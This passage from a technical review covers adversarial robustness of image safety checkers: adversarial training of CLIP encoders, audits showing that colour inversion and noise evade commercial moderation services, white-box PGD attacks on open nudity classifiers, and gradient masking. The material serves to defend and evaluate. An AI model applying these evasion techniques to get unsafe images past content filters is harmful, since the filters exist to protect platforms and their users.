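Changing the weights in step 6 also changes which perturbation is worst, so the update might not make progress on the min-max problem. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that for smooth functions, a small enough step against the gradient at the worst perturbation does lower the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

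Training on an attack with too few steps can fail to make a classifier robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step gradient sign method at a large budget, the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that the method produces and had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same perturbation as many steps. This probably explains why very short attacks are enough in some work on CLIP. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) takes two training settings from earlier methods, one with two steps and a budget of 1/255 and a stronger one with ten steps and a budget of 2/255.

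If training made the inner maximum small for an image, no change within the budget could fool the classifier on that image. This potential guarantee makes the approach attractive, but PGD may not find the worst perturbation. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the losses were tightly clustered with no extreme outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that a network robust to PGD will be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. The experiment makes the conjecture plausible for small images, but it can't rule out a rare perturbation that is much worse.

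Adversarial training also needs a larger network, because separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. The smallest networks in the study learned to classify handwritten digits when trained on ordinary images, but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

### TRADES: clean error plus instability

Since a checker can be stable simply by blocking everything, a training method has to balance stability against accuracy. Zhang and colleagues make this balance explicit by splitting the robust error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong or that some allowed perturbation can make it get wrong:

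$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so a small perturbation can change the predicted label.

They also give an artificial example in which the two goals conflict. Points lie on a line, and their labels alternate in strips so narrow that every point is within ε of the opposite class. A classifier that follows the strips exactly makes no errors on clean points but fails on every attacked point. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so its robust error is lower. Real images are not arranged like this, but some safe and unsafe images may lie close together in the space a checker uses.

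Their method, TRADES, trains on a weighted sum of the two parts. With *β* for the weight (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/*λ*), the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures instability, which is how far the prediction for the perturbed image *x′* can move from the prediction for the original. The program finds *x′* with the same PGD steps, but it must first add a little random noise to the original image. Without the noise, the two predictions would be identical, so the gradient would be zero and the search would have no direction.

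On CIFAR-10, increasing *β* from 0.1 to 1 raised a network's robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Increasing it further to 5 raised robust accuracy by another six points and lowered clean accuracy by about five. With a larger network and *β* = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy and 84.92% clean accuracy, compared with 47.04% and 87.30% for Mądry and colleagues' method.

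The instability term does not use labels, so developers can compute it on unlabelled images. That would be useful for a company with millions of generated images and few annotators. But the term also favours stability around wrong answers. If a checker classifies an explicit oil painting as safe, this term trains it to classify every slightly perturbed copy as safe too. Only the first term can correct the mistake, and only if the training data include such paintings with the right label.

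### Making CLIP robust

Adversarial training of a checker built on CLIP has to change the CLIP encoder itself. Training only the small classification layer on top would take the least compute, but it can't achieve much because that layer receives only CLIP's vector. If a faint perturbation can move an explicit picture's vector to where the vectors of safe pictures lie, no rule applied to the vector can separate the explicit picture from the safe ones.

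Mao and colleagues adapted adversarial training to CLIP in a method called TeCoA, which uses labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. CLIP's text encoder *ψ* turns each class name into a sentence vector *ψ(tₖ)*, where *tₖ* is "A photo of" followed by the name. The image encoder *φ* turns the picture into a vector, and the class score is the cosine between the two, *fₖ(x)* = cos(*φ(x)*, *ψ(tₖ)*). For a picture *x* of class *y*, the loss is

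$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(z)}}$$

PGD finds the perturbed image *z* that CLIP is least likely to classify correctly. Training then adjusts *φ* to move the embedding of *z* back towards that of the correct sentence.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with this training. First, it protects distinctions among ImageNet's classes but may distort everything else, which is a concern for a checker whose categories are not ImageNet classes. Second, it relies on cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, so the length of each image vector can change freely, yet many programs built on CLIP use the full vector.

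Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, *φ*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰, and trains the new one with the loss

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

For each picture, PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's vector farthest from the clean picture's original vector, and the weight update then reduces that distance. The unaltered picture is one of the allowed choices for *z*, so a small loss also means the vectors of clean pictures have barely changed.

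This is why a developer may be able to keep the old classification layer. Suppose the layer is linear, with weights *w*. The new score of any perturbed picture can then differ from the old score of the clean picture by at most

$$\big|w\cdot\phi(z)-w\cdot\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big|\le\|w\|_2\,\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}(x)}$$

If the old score was farther than that from the threshold, no perturbation within the budget can change the verdict. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a similar bound for the cosine between image and text vectors, which Stable Diffusion's filter compares with its thresholds. Under their bound, moving an image vector by 5% of its length changes this cosine by at most 0.1. That may still be too much for a filter with fixed thresholds, so a developer would have to recheck the thresholds after the swap.

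The bounds only help if the loss is small on the relevant images, and Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet. They used ten PGD steps and two epochs, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining any other part. LLaVA still worked with the encoder trained at 2/255, though its average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 71.1 on clean images. On images attacked with the same budget, the score rose from 2.25 to 33.2. With the corresponding TeCoA encoder, LLaVA scored 61.6 on clean images and 28.3 on attacked ones. FARE and TeCoA remain standard baselines for newer methods, as in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

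### The robust encoder on unsafe images

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested such encoders on detecting pornography. Their checker gives each picture the label of the most similar image in a labelled reference set, using the cosine between the two images' vectors to measure similarity. It has no trained classification layer.

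The images came from a public dataset with five categories: drawing, hentai, neutral, porn and sexy. Croce and colleagues used "neutral" as the safe class, "porn" as the unsafe class and "sexy" as a buffer for uncertain cases. The reference set had 500 images from each of these three. The test set had 1,000 other images from the safe and unsafe classes, apparently 500 of each.

The attacker in this test can compute the encoder's gradients but doesn't know the reference set. To disguise an unsafe picture, the attacker takes 16 safe pictures from outside that set and searches for the perturbation that brings the unsafe picture's vector closest to theirs. The search ran for 200 steps of a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, with a budget of 8/255, twice that used to train the robust encoders. Croce and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse, to make safe pictures look unsafe.

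The table gives the percentage of all test images in each class that received the right label. DreamSim, R-LPIPS and LipSim are earlier measures of image similarity, and R-LPIPS and LipSim were designed to be robust.

| Encoder or similarity measure | Unsafe images, clean | Unsafe images, attacked | Safe images, clean | Safe images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.4 | 1.0 |
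| DreamSim (three encoders) | 95.6 | 5.4 | 88.6 | 0.8 |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 7.0 |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 65.8 | 26.2 | 69.2 | 35.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 46.6 |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 50.6 |

Croce and colleagues report clean accuracy above 90% and robust accuracy of 75%, against under 40% for competing methods. Their table supports these figures only for unsafe images. On safe images, FARE's clean accuracy is slightly below 90% and its robust accuracy is about 51%. Unsafe images matter more for a checker, since few people have a reason to get their own harmless pictures blocked. FARE lost little clean accuracy on this task by becoming robust, as its clean scores are within a point of the original CLIP's. The encoder gained its robustness from ImageNet photographs, without any special training on pornography.

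The 75% is probably too high as an estimate of what a determined attacker would face, because the attack pulled each picture towards 16 safe examples instead of searching for the perturbation most likely to change its label. A true worst-case attack could never do worse than leaving the picture alone, but this one sometimes did. With the TeCoA encoder in the table, it lowered the share of unsafe images labelled safe from 9.8% to 8.2%. With a TeCoA encoder of another design, it raised the share of unsafe images labelled correctly from 32.2% to 36.8%. An attacker who knew the reference set could aim at the actual decision rule and would presumably do better.

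Croce and colleagues also compared their method with LAION's detector. They left out the buffer class for this comparison, and leaving it out raises most of the scores. The last row shows a combined checker that blocks an image if either LAION's detector or the FARE checker classifies it as unsafe.

| Checker | Unsafe images, clean | Unsafe images, attacked | Safe images, clean | Safe images, attacked |
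|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6 | 28.2 | 98.2 | 13.1 |
| Original CLIP with reference set | 99.4 | 4.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 |
| FARE with reference set | 98.4 | 82.8 | 92.2 | 56.4 |
| LAION's detector and FARE combined | 99.8 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 9.3 |

LAION's detector was trained on 240,000 images. The FARE checker's reference set was less than 1% of that size, yet its robustness on unsafe images is impressive, and combining the two raises robustness further. However, the combined checker wrongly blocks 10.4% of unaltered safe images, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. On a platform where nearly all uploads are harmless, that increase would matter far more than the gain in robustness. Croce and colleagues accept it because they have dataset filtering in mind, where losing some safe images does little harm.

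The attacks in this table did not use the LAION detector's classification layer. When the attack could use the whole detector, the detector's accuracy fell to 0% on both classes. Croce and colleagues did not test the FARE checker against the equivalent attack, one with full knowledge of its reference set.

They also did not try LAION's existing layer on top of the FARE encoder, which would be the most direct test of whether an old checker can use a new encoder without other changes. FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' robust encoder, has the same basic design as the one in LAION's detector, so the experiment looks easy. Until someone runs it, the case for keeping the old layer rests on the mathematical bounds and the LLaVA results.

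The test also doesn't show how well the method works on diffusion model outputs. Croce and colleagues don't describe any of the test images as generated, and the dataset's publisher, deepghs, doesn't state where its images came from. The scores might well be lower on generated images. Qu and colleagues found that all but one of the classifiers they attacked were less robust on generated images than on real ones, and that generated images tended to get less confident scores. In the terms of TRADES, a larger share of generated images than of real ones probably lies near the decision boundary.

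In one encouraging result on synthetic images, Croce and colleagues tested how often their encoders agreed with people about which of two images was more like a third. FARE raised clean accuracy from 87.2% to 90.6%, and accuracy under attack at 4/255 from zero to 74.3%. Running the attack for 1,000 steps did not change the second figure, and a gradient-free attack found no further failures. They suggest that adversarial training suppresses patterns that mean nothing to people and leaves the encoder more reliant on shape. If so, it might also help a checker handle unfamiliar styles, though judging similarity is a different task from recognising nudity.

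### Direct training on generated images

No published study appears to report the clean accuracy, white-box robustness and robustness to transferred attacks, all measured on the same images, of a nudity classifier adversarially trained on diffusion outputs. A developer choosing a method would want these results.

Muneer and Woo come closest, with a method they describe as adversarial training. On a test with human-written prompts, their classifier reached 92.31% accuracy and 92.89% recall, compared with 90.87% and 78.58% for the best-performing alternative. But they made their few perturbed examples in advance with an existing attack, and describe no step that searches for new perturbations as the classifier changes. This kind of training can teach a classifier to recognise the traces of one attack. Mądry and colleagues note that networks trained on perturbations from other models still fail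 against PGD aimed at the networks themselves. Muneer and Woo's evaluation includes no white-box test, no transfer test, and no comparison with a version trained without the perturbed pairs.

Other work on generated images uses "adversarial" to describe prompts. The detector in *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) checks for unsafe content while the image is being generated, and it reached 93.77% accuracy on prompts written to evade filters. This result is relevant to a hosted generator, but it doesn't measure robustness to pixel changes.

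The missing experiment, a single training run that combines varied data with worst-case perturbations, needs no new method. The min-max objective works with any set of labelled images, so PGD can start from stylised diffusion outputs as easily as from photographs. FARE doesn't need labels, so a developer could run it on whatever its own generator produces.

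## The case that retraining does not make a checker a security boundary

A developer must choose which alterations to train on before releasing a checker, and an attacker can choose one afterwards. The developer may have covered blurs, painting styles and every pixel change up to 4/255, but the attacker can still bend the picture slightly or change its colours. Sceptics therefore expect retraining to reduce errors on the alterations it covers but give no assurance about the rest.

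Let 𝒜 be the set of alterations used in training, and 𝒰 the set of all alterations that leave the unsafe content recognisable. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, study what a developer can do without knowing what 𝒰 contains. The error to reduce is

$$R_{\mathcal U}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal U(x)}\mathbf 1[h(z)\neq y]\Big]$$

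where *h* is the classifier and the term inside the brackets is 1 if any altered version *z* of the image gets the wrong label. Both kinds of retraining work on 𝒜, so neither directly controls errors on alterations in 𝒰 that are missing from it.

Sceptics argue that average accuracy across attacks overstates a checker's security, because an attacker who can choose among several alterations needs only one that works. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10's small photographs against one kind of attack and tested them on twelve. The network that did best against all twelve together had an average accuracy of 51.63% across the attacks, but it labelled only 8.36% of the images correctly under every attack. The attacks used full access to the network, so an attacker without it would do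 less well.

### Distortions left out of training

In a classic study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people at recognising objects under that distortion, but often failed on others. One network was trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It scored at about chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount, although the two kinds of noise look much alike.

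Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve the problem. A network trained on every distortion in the set except one of these two kinds of noise scored 11% to 14% on the missing one. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that nobody can train on every distortion, because the possibilities are unlimited. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) reported in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that the adversarial defences of the time similarly gave little robustness to attacks not used in training.

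Those networks learned from far fewer images than the large pretrained models behind many current checkers. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scale training data already contain blur, noise and JPEG damage, so good scores on these don't prove that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other photographs. The test again used 16 categories, and the distortions ranged in strength from easy to nearly impossible. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, compared with 55.2% for the best human observer and 67.5% for the best vision model.

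This considerably weakens the 2018 result. Unfamiliar distortions still cause many errors, but on average they no longer reduce a good model's accuracy to chance, and newer models may do better still.

It is also hard to tell by eye which distortions a checker needs to be trained on. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 open vision-language models on 49 alterations, most of them at three strengths, for 133 settings in all. On a general test of picture understanding, a severe loss of brightness lowered the average score of the nine main models by 1.6 percentage points, while a mild "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. Greyscale lowered it by 3.2 points and colour inversion by 10.1. The largest drops, mostly from resampling and warping, reached 34 points. Some of the questions probably concern colour or position, so inverting or flipping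 a picture could change the correct answer. Inverting the colours of an explicit picture doesn't make it safe, so the correct answer for a nudity checker would stay the same.

### The audit of commercial services

The July 2026 audit by Alecci and colleagues gives the sceptics their most practical evidence. It tests OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch against seven alterations: two blurs, two kinds of noise, greyscale, swapped colour channels and inverted colours. For the comparison between providers, the team submitted the same 1,000 pornographic images to each service. OpenAI's service flagged 912, Amazon's 962 and Google's 985. Only these flagged images count towards the attack success rates in the table.

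| Alteration | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Colours inverted | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

The last row uses MS-SSIM, a similarity score that compares the structure of two pictures at several scales and equals 1 when they are identical. For each image, Alecci and colleagues used the strongest tested noise that kept the score at or above 0.6. This limit allows visible damage, and stricter limits gave lower rates. With no limit, noise changed OpenAI's verdict on more than 99% of the flagged images at some strength, but that figure means little because very strong noise can destroy the picture.

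The rates also depend on what counts as a flag. Google's service returns likelihoods, and the team counted "likely" or higher as unsafe, so a platform with a lower cut-off might miss fewer images. The cut-off is less likely to explain Amazon's result, because the team counted an image as unsafe if it received any moderation label. Inverting the colours removed every label from nearly 44% of the flagged images.

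Alecci and colleagues also tested OpenAI's service on UnsafeBench images, where colour inversion changed 34.66% of its unsafe verdicts, about four times the rate for the pornographic set. Averaged over all the alterations, self-harm was the most vulnerable of the three categories tested, followed by sexual content and then violence. The service had flagged only 704 of the 3,010 unaltered UnsafeBench images, and many of those verdicts may have been borderline, so that any change could reverse them.

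On a collection of hateful memes, the rate for colour inversion was 21.47%. However, according to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate only in text input, and the team submitted the memes as images. The service presumably flagged them for sexual content, violence or self-harm, so this figure is poor evidence about detecting hate.

Alecci and colleagues conclude that platforms should not treat such services as standalone security boundaries. This is fair for the services at the time, since making the alterations required no knowledge of the classifiers. The conclusion applies most directly to classifiers that check uploads.

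### Would training on these alterations have helped?

The audit doesn't show whether retraining works, because the providers haven't disclosed what they trained on. Amazon and Google haven't described their models' designs in any detail either. If Amazon never trained its classifier on inverted colours, its 43.97% doesn't show that such training fails. Google's 6.29% on the same alteration suggests that a classifier can learn to handle it.

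Fixed changes are also the easiest to add to training data. Every picture has exactly one colour-inverted version, so a developer can generate it and keep the original label. Li and colleagues tried this with their much stranger distortions, fine-tuning a large CLIP-based model on more than 336,000 distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures redrawn as vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with small image patches. On undistorted images it fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. They ran the experiment to check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, and don't recommend it as a way to gain general robustness.

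A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the attacker will switch to another alteration. Applying three of the 133 settings in *VLM-RobustBench* one after another, in any order and with repeats allowed, gives more than 2.3 million combinations, and people can always invent new alterations. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning results cover only the six distortions they trained on, so they don't show how the model would perform on others.

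The argument depends on how poorly training carries over to new alterations, not just on how many alterations are possible. People recognise a nude in a colour negative without having practised on negatives, and a checker might learn to do the same. How well training carries over depends partly on the method. Dai and colleagues trained one network against perturbations with a limited total size (an ℓ₂ limit, as opposed to the per-pixel limit ε). It had 2.08% accuracy under an unfamiliar spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly. They trained another network with an added penalty, similar to the one in TRADES, for changes in its outputs under perturbation. That network reached 48.23% on the same attack.

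A theorem in the paper helps explain this. Let *d* be the farthest an attack can move the network's outputs, averaged over the images. With high probability, the difference between the losses under a new and an old attack satisfies

$$L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{old}}\le M\,(d_{\text{new}}+d_{\text{old}})+D$$

where *M* is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the outputs, and *D* is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. Training can reduce *d*ₒₗ𝒹 directly. The developer can only hope that *d*ₙₑ𝓌 falls with it, because nobody can compute it for an attack that nobody has thought of yet. The bound gives a reason to expect some carry-over but no guarantee, and a security boundary would need the guarantee.

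### Retraining after each failure

A developer who can't anticipate every alteration can collect the failures and train on them. In one setting that Montasser and colleagues analyse, the attacker knows the current classifier, but after each successful attack the developer sees the altered image and its correct label, then updates the classifier. The aim is to limit the total number of successful attacks.

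If some classifier in a given class labels every altered image correctly, an ideal learning algorithm makes at most as many mistakes as the class's Littlestone dimension, a measure of how long an opponent can keep forcing errors. This number is infinite for some very simple classes. For example, if the rule is "block the image when its score exceeds *t*" and *t* can be any real number, the attacker can always pick a score between the highest known safe one and the lowest known unsafe one.

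Real networks store their weights with finite precision, so the dimension can't exceed the total number of bits in the weights. For a network with 4 billion 16-bit weights, that limit is 64 billion successful attacks. The true dimension may be far lower, but the theory still provides little practical reassurance. It also assumes that the developer learns of every successful attack, but when a real checker passes an unsafe image, the developer doesn't know until someone reports it.

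Dai and colleagues tested repeated retraining. They first trained against ℓ₂ perturbations, then introduced the spatial attack, perturbations with a per-pixel limit, and recolouring, one at a time. The table gives accuracy (%) under each attack, and the last column gives the percentage of images that the network labelled correctly under all four.

| Training so far | ℓ₂ | Spatial | Per-pixel | Recolouring | All four |
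|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ only | 69.7 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| then spatial only | 45.45 | 54.5 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 5.87 |
| then per-pixel only | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.74 |
| then recolouring only | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.6 | 69.03 | 2.49 |
| All four in turn, with replay and penalty | 68.14 | 58.5 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 |

Fine-tuning on only the newest attack fixed the latest failure, but after three updates the network was almost as weak against the spatial attack as it had been at the start. Replaying earlier attacks and penalising changes in the outputs largely prevented this forgetting. But about 65% of the images still failed under at least one of the four attacks, even though the network had by then trained on all of them. Forgetting wasn't the main obstacle, because training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image took more than twice as long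 and raised the share of images classified correctly under all four to only 37.44%.

Most of this came from the penalty, before any retraining. The network trained with the penalty against only ℓ₂ perturbations already had 31.27% accuracy under all four attacks, and three rounds of updates added less than four percentage points.

An operator can update a checker without training it. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes CaseLaw, a system that compares content with a library of past moderation decisions. When the policy changes, the operator edits the library rather than the models. An operator could presumably add a newly missed picture the same way, much faster than by retraining. But the models that describe and compare pictures stay fixed, so an alteration that causes errors in those models could lead the system to the wrong precedents.

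Commercial providers retrain on failures but publish little about how. In its April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote that it had improved its safety classifier with "new training to address the feedback we've collected". The September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 repeats the phrase. Neither card specifies what the feedback contained, how often OpenAI retrains, or whether it checks that older failures stay fixed, and neither reports a test on altered images.

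The results in the later card are compatible with a modest improvement. OpenAI tested each system on the same set of adversarial prompts. The earlier system showed the user an unsafe image for 1.64% of them, compared with 1.09% and 1.41% for the two new models. Neither difference was statistically significant. The new generators also produced safe images more often, so even a significant drop would not have shown how much of it came from retraining the classifier.

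The April card shows that a change in the generator can lower a checker's catch rate even when no attacker changes tactics. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, in which the system reasons about a request before drawing. On the same prompts, thinking mode produced violating images much less often than standard mode, but the image check caught only 76.9% of them, compared with 87.3% in standard mode. The remaining violations may have been harder to recognise. In thinking mode, 12.5% of violating images got past both the prompt check and the image check, compared with 3.9% in standard mode.

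## How much robustness survives an attacker who knows the classifier

Few users of a hosted generator can mount a white-box attack on its checker, but anyone can download NudeNet, LAION's detector or the CLIP encoder inside many other checkers. White-box tests can also show the most damage that a given kind of change can do, but only if the attack is strong enough to find it, which matters a great deal for retrained checkers.

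### Classifiers with no defence

Qu and colleagues attacked the seven open classifiers in UnsafeBench, leaving out GPT-4V because its gradients are not public. For each classifier, they drew 500 images that it had labelled correctly, changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 (2.55/255), and repeated the test with two more samples. Gaussian noise and the fast gradient sign method took one step each. PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, took up to 100 steps. The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of the five conventional classifiers on real images.

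| Classifier | Gaussian noise | Gradient sign | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0 | 70.7 | 0.1 | 32.1 | 50.7 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 100.0 | 60.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 41.3 |
| LAION's detector | 99.9 | 60.3 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 |
| NudeNet | 100.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 29.9 |

On generated images, PGD left the same five with between 0% and 0.3%, or at most one or two images in 500.

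PGD changed 998 of every 1,000 correct labels, so Q16's average of 41.7% overstates its robustness to this attack. Gaussian noise alone adds about 25 points to every average. NudeNet has the lowest average, and Qu and colleagues conclude from this that classifiers built on large pre-trained models are more robust than those trained from scratch. Under PGD, however, the five classifiers show no difference in robustness.

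The figures count missed unsafe images and false alarms together, so they don't show which type of error was easier to cause. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make multimodal guardrails classify safe inputs as unsafe. An attacker could use these to overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms.

### PerspectiveVision's high score

The two open vision-language models kept far more of their correct labels under PGD attacks than the conventional classifiers did. PerspectiveVision, the version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on UnsafeBench, kept even more, although its training data contained no perturbed images.

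| Model and test images | Gaussian noise | Gradient sign | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, real | 94.5 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| LLaVA, generated | 95.9 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 46.9 |
| InstructBLIP, real | 99.5 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 16.3 |
| InstructBLIP, generated | 99.9 | 64.8 | 56.5 | 32.4 |
| PerspectiveVision, UnsafeBench test set | 98.6 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| PerspectiveVision, outside generated images | 96.6 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 88.4 |

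If the last two rows are right, varied training data can provide much of the robustness expected from adversarial training, with fewer resources. Qu and colleagues credit the diverse generated images in the training set. In the four conventional classifiers they examined, the images that attacks flipped tended to have the lowest confidence scores, which presumably put them closest to the decision boundary. Fine-tuning could have improved robustness by moving such images farther from that boundary.

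Some of the paper's other results don't fit this explanation well. MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images, and its robust accuracy under PGD was 0.1% on both generated and real images. It had only 800 training images, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Qu and colleagues also trained two kinds of CLIP classifier on the UnsafeBench data, which would have been a better control, but they report no attacks on them. If PGD had also reduced the robust accuracy of those classifiers to near zero, the data alone could not have explained PerspectiveVision's score.

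PerspectiveVision also depends on LLaVA's CLIP encoder, which LLaVA's usual fine-tuning leaves unchanged. With a smaller attack budget than UnsafeBench's, Schlarmann and colleagues removed nearly all of LLaVA's score on captioning and question answering, and more than half even when the encoder was adversarially trained. The answer to a question with two options may be harder to change than a caption, but it would be surprising if a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder kept more than 90% of its correct labels under a strong attack.

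The other possible explanation is that the attack was weak. With a conventional classifier, PGD can follow the gradient of the score that decides the label. A vision-language model answers in text, and Qu and colleagues used a second language model, RoBERTa, to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain. Raising the loss on the original answer might only have produced text unrelated to safety. They therefore set a target answer for the opposite class, such as "unsafe" for a safe image, and searched for the perturbation *δ* that made it most likely:

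$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.01} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

The search stopped when RoBERTa assigned the model's answer to the opposite class or the steps ran out. But the gradient came from the likelihood of one wording of the opposite verdict, not from RoBERTa's classification. A perturbation can make that wording more likely without changing the model's answer, and the model could express the same verdict in many other ways.

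The results for the untuned models give reason to suspect that PGD overstates the robustness of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. PGD was more effective than DeepFool against all five conventional classifiers, but less effective against these two models. On real images, LLaVA scored 71.2% under PGD and only 45.8% under DeepFool. Because the two attacks had the same budget, a working perturbation was available to PGD wherever DeepFool succeeded, and PGD must have missed one for roughly a quarter of the images or more. PGD's 100 steps lowered LLaVA's score by only 7 points more than a single gradient step did, compared with about 50 points for Q16.

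The test of PerspectiveVision was not necessarily as weak. DeepFool and PGD gave nearly the same results, which is mildly reassuring, but both attacks use gradients through the same model, so both could fail if those gradients were uninformative. Qu and colleagues report no step size, random restarts or gradient-free attack. The high score is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error with 500 images is only about one percentage point.

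Even at face value, 92.6% is an optimistic estimate of robustness against an attacker who can try several methods. If Qu and colleagues used the same 500 images for all four perturbations, between 80.8% and 92.6% of the images survived all four, depending on how much the failures overlapped. On the outside generated images, the range was 64.8% to 88.4%.

### Gradient masking

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because every failure an attack finds is real but the attack may miss others. Gradient masking makes the bound much too high, because the gradients give the attack no useful direction.

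It can happen without any intention to mislead. Take a checker with one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and let the margin *m* be the correct class's score minus the other. The standard training loss and its gradient with respect to the image are

$$L=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \nabla_x L=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m$$

At a margin of 3, the fraction in front of the gradient is about 0.047. Multiplying both scores by 10 changes neither the labels nor which perturbations can change them, so the checker is exactly as robust as before. But the margin is now 30, and the fraction is about 10⁻¹³. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic its small size would not matter. But some 16-bit number formats round such a value to zero, which leaves PGD with no sign to use.

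This matters for PerspectiveVision because fine-tuning often makes a model more confident. Images may then lie farther from the decision boundary, which would be real robustness, or the scores may only be larger and the gradients weaker. Robust accuracy under a single PGD attack can be high in either case. DeepFool divides the score by the size of its gradient, so multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change its steps. That may be why it did better than PGD on the untuned models, though Qu and colleagues don't investigate the reason.

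Preprocessing can mask gradients too. If a service rounds pixel values or compresses an image before classifying it, the gradient through that step is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based attack may then fail even though the classifier is no more robust.

### What a sound test needs

A careful evaluator runs several attacks, using more than one loss, and counts an image as robust only if they all fail. If the loss is the margin itself, its gradient doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. This loss would also suit vision-language checkers. For ShieldGemma 2, the margin would be the difference between the log-likelihoods of "Yes" and "No".

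More steps and random restarts make an attack less likely to fail because its search got stuck. If one random start finds a working perturbation with probability 0.1, 20 independent starts find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Raising the perturbation budget checks whether the attack works. At a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy must fall to zero. If it levels off well above zero, the attack is faulty.

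AutoAttack combines several of these precautions. It consists of two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and use different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, and a random search that needs no gradients. In its developers' tests on published defences, it lowered almost all of the reported robust accuracies. One of its losses requires at least three classes, so an evaluator testing a binary safe/unsafe checker has to replace it, for example with the plain margin.

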